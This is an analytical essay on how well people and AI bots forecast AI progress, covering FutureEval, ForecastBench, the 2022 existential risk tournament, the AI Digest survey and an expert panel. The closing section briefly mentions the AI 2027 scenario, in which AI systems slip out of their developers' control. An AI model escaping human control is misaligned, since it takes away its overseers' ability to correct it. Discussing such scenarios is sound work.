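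Goel and colleagues took this as a sign that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people and AI systems were statistically tied. Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, returned to the argument in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), comparing most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He argued that AI may become slightly better than the best people at forecasting but not much better, even if it far surpasses them at most other things. He limited the claim to the next couple of years and allowed that "all bets are off" for a true superintelligence. Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), giving about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans.

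Alexander's first objection is that 3% looks small only because every method predicts football badly. The home-advantage rule alone had an error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. So the market's extra knowledge reduced the error half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

If we treat the market as the best achievable forecast and apply the completeness formula from the previous section, the simple football rule achieved about 68% of the possible improvement in squared error. The simple film model achieved about 98%, measured from a baseline of predicting average takings for every film. The film result therefore supports Reeves's view that returns diminish quickly, at least when the market is the benchmark.

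Sports are also a poor guide because their organizers try to make them unpredictable, using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the test on games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But a team counted as "winning" if it had won nine of its last 16 games, so many of these matches were probably still close.

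World events are easier to predict than football. Alexander calculates that football markets improve on the Brier score of someone who always says 50% by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, improve on it by 0.13. Part of the difference comes from questions that are nearly settled in advance, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The football figures therefore don't apply to geopolitics, but the comparison doesn't show how much improvement remains possible.

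Alexander suggests that some questions about AI may be close to the opposite of a sports match, because someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything relevant to, for example, whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Nobody has that understanding now, so even if Alexander is right, the ceiling on accuracy could be far lower for today's forecasters than for such a person.

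To put numbers on the possible gains, Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, Metaculus's professionals score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. There are three "anchors" for how high AI might go:

- If AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on Samotsvety, a highly successful forecasting team, as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
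- If the best human forecasters are as far from perfect play as the best human chess players, it reaches 85.

If a prediction market is at 50% for an event that later happens, forecasters at these three levels would say 54%, 56% and 62% on average.

The anchors are very weak evidence, as Alexander admits. Some of the reference points are guesses made with help from AI. The second anchor puts Samotsvety at 50, based on results the team chose to publish, but a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic, which would lower the anchor from 65 to 45. The chess figure depends on converting a handicap in pawns into forecasting points, and there is no reason to think the two are comparable. A more basic problem is that two of the anchors are calculated by assuming the next improvement will be as large as one past improvement, without evidence that forecasting can still improve that much.

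### AI forecasters catch up with professionals

Direct contests between people and AI are better evidence. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI bots. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions on politics, business, science and other subjects, and the professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

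The head-to-head score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the professionals did better. On yes-or-no questions, −20 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores for all six seasons:

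| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, inferred from the p-value |

The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four seasons. They also led in both 2026 seasons, but by margins that chance could easily explain (a one-sided p of 0.247 in spring and a two-sided p of 0.935 in summer). The bots' improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is clearly real, since the two intervals are far apart, but the further change in summer is not significant (p = 0.784). When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and still held the top four in summer.

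AI systems have also done well in open competition, taking the top two places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). While that contest was still running, De Neufville cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

Results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the models. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached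 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models had probably caught up.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone with little chance to update their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise them. It also complained that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, don't resemble the ones decision makers ask.

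The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection about the old human scores is sound. The people and the AI systems answered different questions at different times, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, points out that the superforecasters' result on market questions depends on just 57 that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should provide more recent human scores.

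### Whether similar scores mean that forecasters have reached the ceiling

The best people and the best machines can end up with the same score for reasons other than both having reached the limit of what is possible.

Forecasters may get similar scores because they copy the same market price. ForecastBench includes the market price in its market questions, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 on its index when they had the price and 51.5 when they did not. Always answering 50% scores 50, so nearly all of the models' apparent skill on these questions came from the market. They would have scored higher, at 70.9, by repeating the price unchanged. The superforecasters had the prices too, so similar scores may reflect only how good those prices were.

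Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests. The two strongest results came from an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast. Both would count as significantly better than the market if tested alone, which is defensible because other people had singled them out in advance. If either advantage is real, market prices are not the best possible forecast.

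FutureEval is less open to this problem because the bots can't see the professionals' answers, but both teams can read the same news and look at markets on similar questions. They may also share habits. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to expect slow change and put extra weight on the status quo, the same rule that may have misled superforecasters about AI. A bot that follows this rule will tend to be right when human forecasters are right, and to miss the same sudden changes.

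The scores could also be similar because bots are still improving and are only now passing professionals. The bots were 20 points behind in Q2 2025, and the gap was close to zero in the only two results since then. Those two results fit both a plateau at the human level and a steady rise past it. If bots remain level with professionals for several more years, even as developers spend heavily on improving them, the case for a ceiling will become much stronger.

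Some evidence already suggests that the bots could improve. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that the bots can't read some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. The first problem is a small information gap, and the other two are forecaster error. If the bots match the professionals despite these faults, fixing the faults should take them past the professionals' score. But we don't know how much the faults lower the bots' scores, and the effect could be very small.

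As the previous section showed, if two forecasters have the same information and give different probabilities, they can't both be at the ceiling. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the teams were clearly giving different forecasts. The confidence interval implies that their scores on a question typically differed by about 18 points, roughly the gap when one team gives the actual outcome 50% and the other gives it 60%. Averaging two such forecasts improves the Brier score by only 0.0025. So the disagreement shows that the teams had different information or that at least some error was avoidable, but it reveals very little avoidable error. Both teams would have to share any large avoidable error, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

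### Replaying a game to observe the full range of outcomes

To detect shared errors, researchers need to know the true chance of an event, which they can't observe in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use Freeciv instead, a computer game in which players develop civilizations, trade and fight wars. Researchers can save a game partway through and replay it many times from that point. If one civilization conquers another in 300 of 1,000 replays, the chance of that event was 30%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

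They can then calculate forecaster error and irreducible uncertainty directly. This would work even if all the forecasters made the same mistake, because the replays provide a standard independent of their forecasts.

The ceiling would still depend on what forecasters could see. If they have the entire saved game, replays from that position give the ceiling. If they have only a written summary, researchers would need to run replays from many positions that fit the summary. By varying how much forecasters see, researchers could measure an information gap separately from irreducible uncertainty. The bias, information and noise model can't do this with tournament data.

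Satopää and colleagues recommended this kind of test and ran a small version. People predicted how simple programs would behave in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. One group saw about twice as many rounds as the others, another saw a record with random mistakes, and a third saw a record whose mistakes all made the programs look less cooperative. The fitted model correctly detected the extra information, the noise and the bias.

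Replays could therefore show whether skilled people and AI systems get close to the ceiling in a complicated world, and whether they stop there. The answer would be harder to apply to AI progress, because Freeciv has a fixed list of technologies and the players know what each one does. AI research is hard to forecast in large part because nobody has such a list.

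## The 2022 existential risk tournament, scored on its AI questions

Nobody can rerun AI research from 2022, so the evidence about AI has to come from comparing forecasts made at the time with what happened. The 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or threats to human survival in general.

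*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first answered alone. They then joined online groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. (That account counts 59 questions. Some asked about several dates, which probably explains the institute's count of 172.)

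Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) recommended reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament used it for long-run questions and also gave prizes for good written arguments. The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that if everyone shares a mistake, a forecaster who predicts that mistake gets a good score.

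*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of debate. If the experts had known important facts that the superforecasters lacked, some of those facts would probably have come out and brought the forecasts closer together. The lack of movement is only weak evidence against an information gap, though, because the debate may not have been very good. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten most of the question.

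The experts were also an unusual group. Another commenter there gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Few of the experts specialized in AI, and Hadshar counts five to nine AI experts on the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. If the benchmark questions had as few AI experts, two or three people could have changed the expert figures substantially.

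### The AI forecasts and the results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. They cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. (The tournament is better known for its estimates of extinction risk, which had almost no correlation with accuracy on these questions.)

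Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The table shows the probabilities that superforecasters and experts gave to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

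| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters gave the outcome less probability every time.

The benchmark figures are harder to interpret than the Olympiad one because the answer to a benchmark question is a number. A sensible forecaster gives almost no probability to a score of exactly 84.3%, so a scorer has to choose a range around the result or count every score at least that high. The institute's summary reports the probability of "the achieved outcomes" without defining the range of scores they cover, and the probability depends heavily on that range.

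Suppose an ideal forecaster expects a score of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the result is exactly 80%. This forecaster gave a 50% chance to a score of at least 80%, a 20% chance to a score between 77.5% and 82.5%, and an 8% chance to a score between 79% and 81%. A rival who expected 70%, with the same standard deviation, gave a 16% chance to a score of at least 80% and a 12% chance to a score between 77.5% and 82.5%. A forecaster whose expectation was exactly right could therefore have given a probability of only 20%, so the experts' 25% for MMLU might be excellent or mediocre.

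The ratio between the groups is safer to use, as long as the institute applied the same range to both. In the example, the ideal forecaster gives the result about 1.6 times as much probability as the rival does, whether the range is five points wide or two. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the experts outperformed the superforecasters on AI than of how badly either group did.

The Olympiad question has a different complication, because forecasters predicted a date. Hadshar reports that, for advanced AI, participants gave the years by which they thought it 5%, 50% and 95% likely to have arrived. The superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. They therefore gave less than a 5% chance of arrival by 2030, but we can't tell how much less. If the probability builds up evenly between 2022 and 2035, it reaches 3.1% by 2030. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale)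 through the first two dates gives 0.8%. The choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of almost four, which is as large as the gap between the superforecasters and the experts on the Olympiad. If the Olympiad forecasts had the same format, "under 5%" is a safer description of the superforecasters' view than 2.3%.

### Four misses or one

How bad the AI forecasts look depends heavily on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, we can multiply their probabilities. The chance of all four together was then about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 according to the experts, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Bad luck would be an implausible explanation for the superforecasters' results. Someone who began undecided about which group had the better probabilities should end up more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

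But the outcomes were not independent. Large language models produced all three benchmark results, and the system that won Olympiad gold also worked in natural language. If a single cause drove all four, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio would then fall to 3.7 to 1, the same as for the Olympiad alone, and the undecided person would end up 79% sure.

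The truth is probably in between, but the ratio need not be halfway between 4 and 65. Suppose both groups imagined a fast future and a slow one. In the fast future, the chances of the four outcomes, in the table's order, are 70%, 60%, 80% and 20%. In the slow future, each outcome is much less likely. If the superforecasters gave the fast future a 10% chance and the experts 30%, suitable chances for the slow future would reproduce every probability in the table. If the outcomes are also independent within each future, the joint chance of all four is about 1 in 150 for the superforecasters and 1 in 50 for the experts, a ratio of about 3.

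The ratio is only 3 to 1, even though no outcome in this example guarantees any other. The MATH and MMLU results alone would make either group more than 99% sure that the fast future had arrived. After that, the other two results provide very little evidence about which group had been right to begin with.

In this example, the superforecasters made one questionable judgment, giving fast progress a 10% chance, and it affected all their AI forecasts. Fast progress could have occurred even if that estimate was reasonable. It was bad judgment only if the evidence in 2022 supported a much higher figure, and the four outcomes can't settle that. The experts' four forecasts likewise depended on one judgment about the pace of progress, so they deserve credit for roughly one good judgment, not four.

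Even allowing for the dependence, the superforecasters' probabilities may have been too low. A single shared mistake can also do more damage than four unrelated ones. For example, a government that prepares for four separate surprises, each with about a 10% chance, may assume it will never face more than one or two at once.

### Simple rules, averages and the two groups

The institute also compared the participants with simple rules and with each other. These comparisons are a more direct test of avoidable error, though they cover all 38 questions, not only the ones about AI.

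Individual forecasters' failure to beat "no change" is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts "no" does well on those. Their failure to beat trend extrapolation is stronger evidence. Extrapolation did well partly because some quantities moved slowly and kept to their trends. Forecasters could have looked up those trends, so at least some of the error on such questions was probably avoidable.

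Neither result carries over to AI. If forecasters expected at least some improvement on the benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been further off than theirs, because scores rose by more than they expected. On the Olympiad, a forecast of zero probability for gold would also have scored worse than the superforecasters.

Trend extrapolation could have done better or worse than people on the benchmarks, depending on the trend. If a score rises from 10% to 50% in one year, a straight line takes it to an impossible 130% two years later, while an S-shaped curve that can't pass 100% takes it to 99%. A line through several earlier years of slow progress might give a much lower figure than either. Unless someone chooses the rule before seeing the results, it is too easy to find one that would have worked. Extrapolation is even harder for the Olympiad, because AI had won no medals by 2022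 and there was no series of results to extrapolate.

Averaging gives clearer evidence of avoidable error. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. The median adds no facts that the participants didn't already have. Much of the gain probably came from canceling noise, as in the tournaments on world events. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

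Averaging can't improve the AI forecasts in the same way, because the percentages in the table already describe whole groups. Most of the noise in individual judgments should have canceled out, leaving shared error, missing information or bad luck. The participants couldn't have learned which of these it was by agreeing more. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%, but a group can also converge on a wrong date.

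The superforecasters' written arguments on that question suggest that they had not simply overlooked recent progress. Hadshar lists the teams' reasons for expecting advanced AI later, including a possible shortage of training data, diminishing returns and the poor record of earlier AI predictions. Some participants thought that others were paying too much attention to the recent past. If the same reasoning lay behind the benchmark forecasts, the forecasters knew about the trend and chose to discount it, which may have been a reasonable judgment at the time.

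The groups' disagreement is also a sign of avoidable error. If both had the same information after months of debate, their average avoidable error is at least the variance of their two forecasts. That minimum is 0.001 for the Olympiad and 0.014 for QuALITY, the largest of the four. Both are small, but they exclude any error the groups shared.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants, so some combination of skill, knowledge and effort made a large difference. Trend extrapolation did at least as well as either superforecasters or experts, so their equal scores probably don't mean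 that both were close to the limit of what can be predicted. The climate questions suggest that each group did better on different questions and that these differences cancelled out in the overall score.

### Opposite misses on climate technology

Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

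The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. They were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on the other two. This weakens the case that the AI experts had better information, because people may simply expect more from the technology they work on, and AI may just be the field where that optimism was more accurate. But each field had different experts, so the AI experts may have been well informed while the energy experts were not. Two climate questions are too few to decide between these explanations.

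A forecaster who had raised every technology forecast would have done better on AI but worse on the climate questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. To do better on both, they would have needed a reason in 2022 to treat AI differently.

The Olympiad forecast is also an example picked in hindsight, well known because it missed. Adding the three benchmark forecasts helps less than it seems to, because the same advances in language models could have pushed all four results in the same direction.

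We can check for selection bias by looking at AI questions that nobody chose for their surprising answers. An analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy covers a different tournament, held on Metaculus with prize money. Forecasters there also underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated computing power, measures based on research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The tendency to underestimate AI therefore doesn't extend to every measure.

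The XPT superforecasters seem to have underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. The experts' median was $60 million, which Epoch AI estimated such a run already cost when the comparison came out. Metaculus forecasts of computing power, however, were too high, so it is unclear whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate resources.

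*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in an earlier contest, which began in 2021, results on benchmarks such as MATH had already far exceeded what forecasters thought likely. This makes it less likely that the XPT misses are only a product of selection. But the two sets of misses may not be independent, because some of the same advances may lie behind both.

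More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. On its own, a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but much of that evidence would overlap with the 2025 results. The questions on labor force participation and the software industry's share of the US economy should add more new information, because AI can do very well on tests without changing either figure much.

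## Yearly surveys and expert panels scored against results

Forecasters who predict only a year or two ahead soon find out whether they were right and can use what they learn in their next forecast. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt recruited forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU over the following four years. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters predicted about 52% for 2025. According to *AI forecasting one year in*, the best score was already 50.3% in 2022, nearly the level predicted for 2025.

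The contest's website may have made the misses look worse, because it limited how wide a forecast could be. One participant thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result without the limit, but he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above his range. Steinhardt scored the next round in *AI forecasting two years in* and found that experts had done fairly well.

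### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed people on where AI would be at the end of that year. It recruited mainly through posts on X and its newsletter, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The respondents were not a typical group, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

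The table shows the median forecasts. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the starting values include o3's scores where it had any.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
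| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

A forecast of no change would have done far worse than the forecasters on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed by 9 points. The forecasters missed by 7, because the score rose only a little more than half as much as they expected. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have had about one-eighth of the forecasters' error.

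The respondents' written reasons help explain the biggest benchmark miss, which was on Cybench. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, which may have been bad judgment. Many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because skill at cyberattacks invites scrutiny, a guess that could easily have been right.

Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks, so their error was detectable without any results. The median forecast closely matched the result, but this is less impressive than it looks because the result covers only five of the tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. For OSWorld, a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, so the test people forecast was somewhat different from the one eventually scored.

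The revenue miss was the most striking, and about half of it may have come from the question. The $4.7 billion starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. The same multiple of the December figure would have been $21.8 billion. If respondents were multiplying in this way, the old starting value accounts for a factor of 1.36 in the miss, and faster growth than they expected accounts for a factor of 1.40. The first factor is an information gap. The second could be forecaster error or bad luck, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which few companies have ever achieved.

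Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result. Across the seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained the result, but the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. The overall figure is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated respondents, although the 906 ranges are not independent tests because they cover the same seven outcomes.

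AI Futures Project, the organization behind the survey's questions, argues in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that respondents' being about right on benchmarks doesn't show that the world is on track for their median date of 2030 for human-level AI. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did at least as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner (the difference was not statistically significant, with p = 0.39). Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores therefore don't tell us which group is right about 2030, since people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they imply for human-level AI.

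A new survey closed on January 25, 2026. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and they run to the end of that year.

### A monthly panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which began in June 2025, is larger and more varied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports 339 experts in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

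Each month's survey has five or six questions on subjects such as investment, electricity use, benchmark scores and jobs. For most quantities, panelists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles to show how unsure they are. They see the latest known value and detailed rules for deciding the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy, and typically spend 44 minutes on a survey. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions to track how the same people change their minds.

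People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. Giving them less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

Several of the panel's forecasts already look too low. Todd (2026), a panel member who writes about AI, reviews them, including his own misses, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low, but they may still have overestimated growth. They had been told that the share in late 2024 was 2%, and the researchers who produced that number later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the share grew by about 40%, while the panelists had expected it to double.

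The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, missed by more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

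However, a reader pointed out below the article that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15.) Luck matters a lot in such a short test. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time has a 16% chance of getting at least five right. If five equally good models each took a fresh test of 15 problems, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them got five or more right. The question counts the best score by any model, so forecasters should have allowed for lucky scores as well as for progress. Those who didn't made an avoidable mistake about statistics rather than about AI.

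In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the median forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, more than seven months before the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he considered that on track.

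The same survey asked when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The experts' forecast for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, so they must have expected a marked slowdown. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, the reverse of the 2022 tournament.

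Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies were already at $100 billion in July. Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* gives similar figures for that summer, with over $40 billion for OpenAI and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic.

### Four forecasts of the same mathematics score

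FrontierMath allows the most direct comparison between groups because several of them forecast the score for the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%.

| Group | When they answered | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 Metaculus users | December 2024 or later | 65.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% |
| Experts on the panel | Summer 2025 | 31% |
| Public on the panel | Summer 2025 | 27% |

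The panel's first forecast was for January 1, 2026, according to its white paper, and was about 10 points too low. Todd mistakenly gives the date as the end of 2026. Since he puts the score at 94% by September of that year, his date would make the forecast more than 60 points too low.

The experts' larger error is still surprising, because they answered months after the AI Digest respondents, knew more and had less time left to predict. It looks like a clear case of forecaster error.

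Under the rules for scoring the forecasts, the two groups were predicting the same thing. Epoch AI's own tests settled both questions, and both results came before Epoch revised the benchmark. But the groups were given different starting scores. The AI Digest survey gave o3's score as 24%, which was OpenAI's own measurement, while o3's highest score in Epoch's tests was 18.7%. The panel used Epoch's figures and showed its members a best score of 19%.

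The AI Digest respondents expected a rise from 24% to 40%, an increase of two thirds, and the experts expected a rise from 19% to 31%, an increase of 63%. If the AI Digest respondents had seen Epoch's figure and expected the same proportional growth, they would have forecast roughly the experts' 31%. The experts also expected that growth in about half the time. The AI Digest respondents may therefore owe their accuracy to a starting value that was too high, which compensated for expecting too little growth.

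The respondents' median forecast of 40% was close to the result, but it combined two groups whose own medians were not especially close. About a third of the respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best score was 2%. Epoch reports that the median before o3 was around 30% below the result and the median afterwards around 10% above it. If these are percentage points, the two groups forecast roughly 10% and 50%.

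The result was well within the range the experts had allowed for. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, and so a slightly higher chance to a score of at least 40.7%, the actual result. If two forecasters had given bell curves as wide as the typical expert's, one centered on 31% and the other on 40%, the result would favor the second by only about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence of better judgment.

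More than three quarters of the experts gave a median forecast below the result, which is stronger evidence that some of the error was avoidable. In August 2025, after they had answered, a Gemini 2.5 model scored 29%, which was already 10 points of the 12-point gain the median expert had expected for the rest of the year. But the experts had all seen the same chart and starting value, so they could easily have made the same mistake or had the same bad luck.

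Well-informed people also overestimated progress. The best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 was below the middle half of the Metaculus forecast, which ran from 52% to 78.5%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Epoch's analyst had expected the score to clearly exceed 50% and had thought even 75% reasonable. He later said he had trusted the benchmark's difficulty levels too much and overreacted to o3.

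The panel's longer-range forecasts were 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Todd's much higher figure of 94% in September 2026 is for a different version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The panel's rules require a score on the original problems, with a special evaluation if necessary.

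If a model solved 94% of the sound problems and all 42% that are faulty were too faulty to earn credit, it would score about 55% on the original test, which matches the forecast for 2027. With the same 94%, it would beat the 2030 forecast of 75% only if fewer than 20% of the problems were too faulty to earn credit. Many of the errors are probably minor, so the model would probably score well above 55%, but we don't know how serious the errors were, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

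### The AI 2027 scenario and other overshoots

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how companies might automate AI research within a few years and then lose control of the resulting systems. Many readers thought its timeline was extremely fast. Its authors have since graded it, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

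At a pace of 80%, the world takes 15 months to get as far as the scenario does in 12. After a year and a half, a pace of 70% to 90% leaves the world about two to five months behind the scenario. For comparison, the panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was off by five years.

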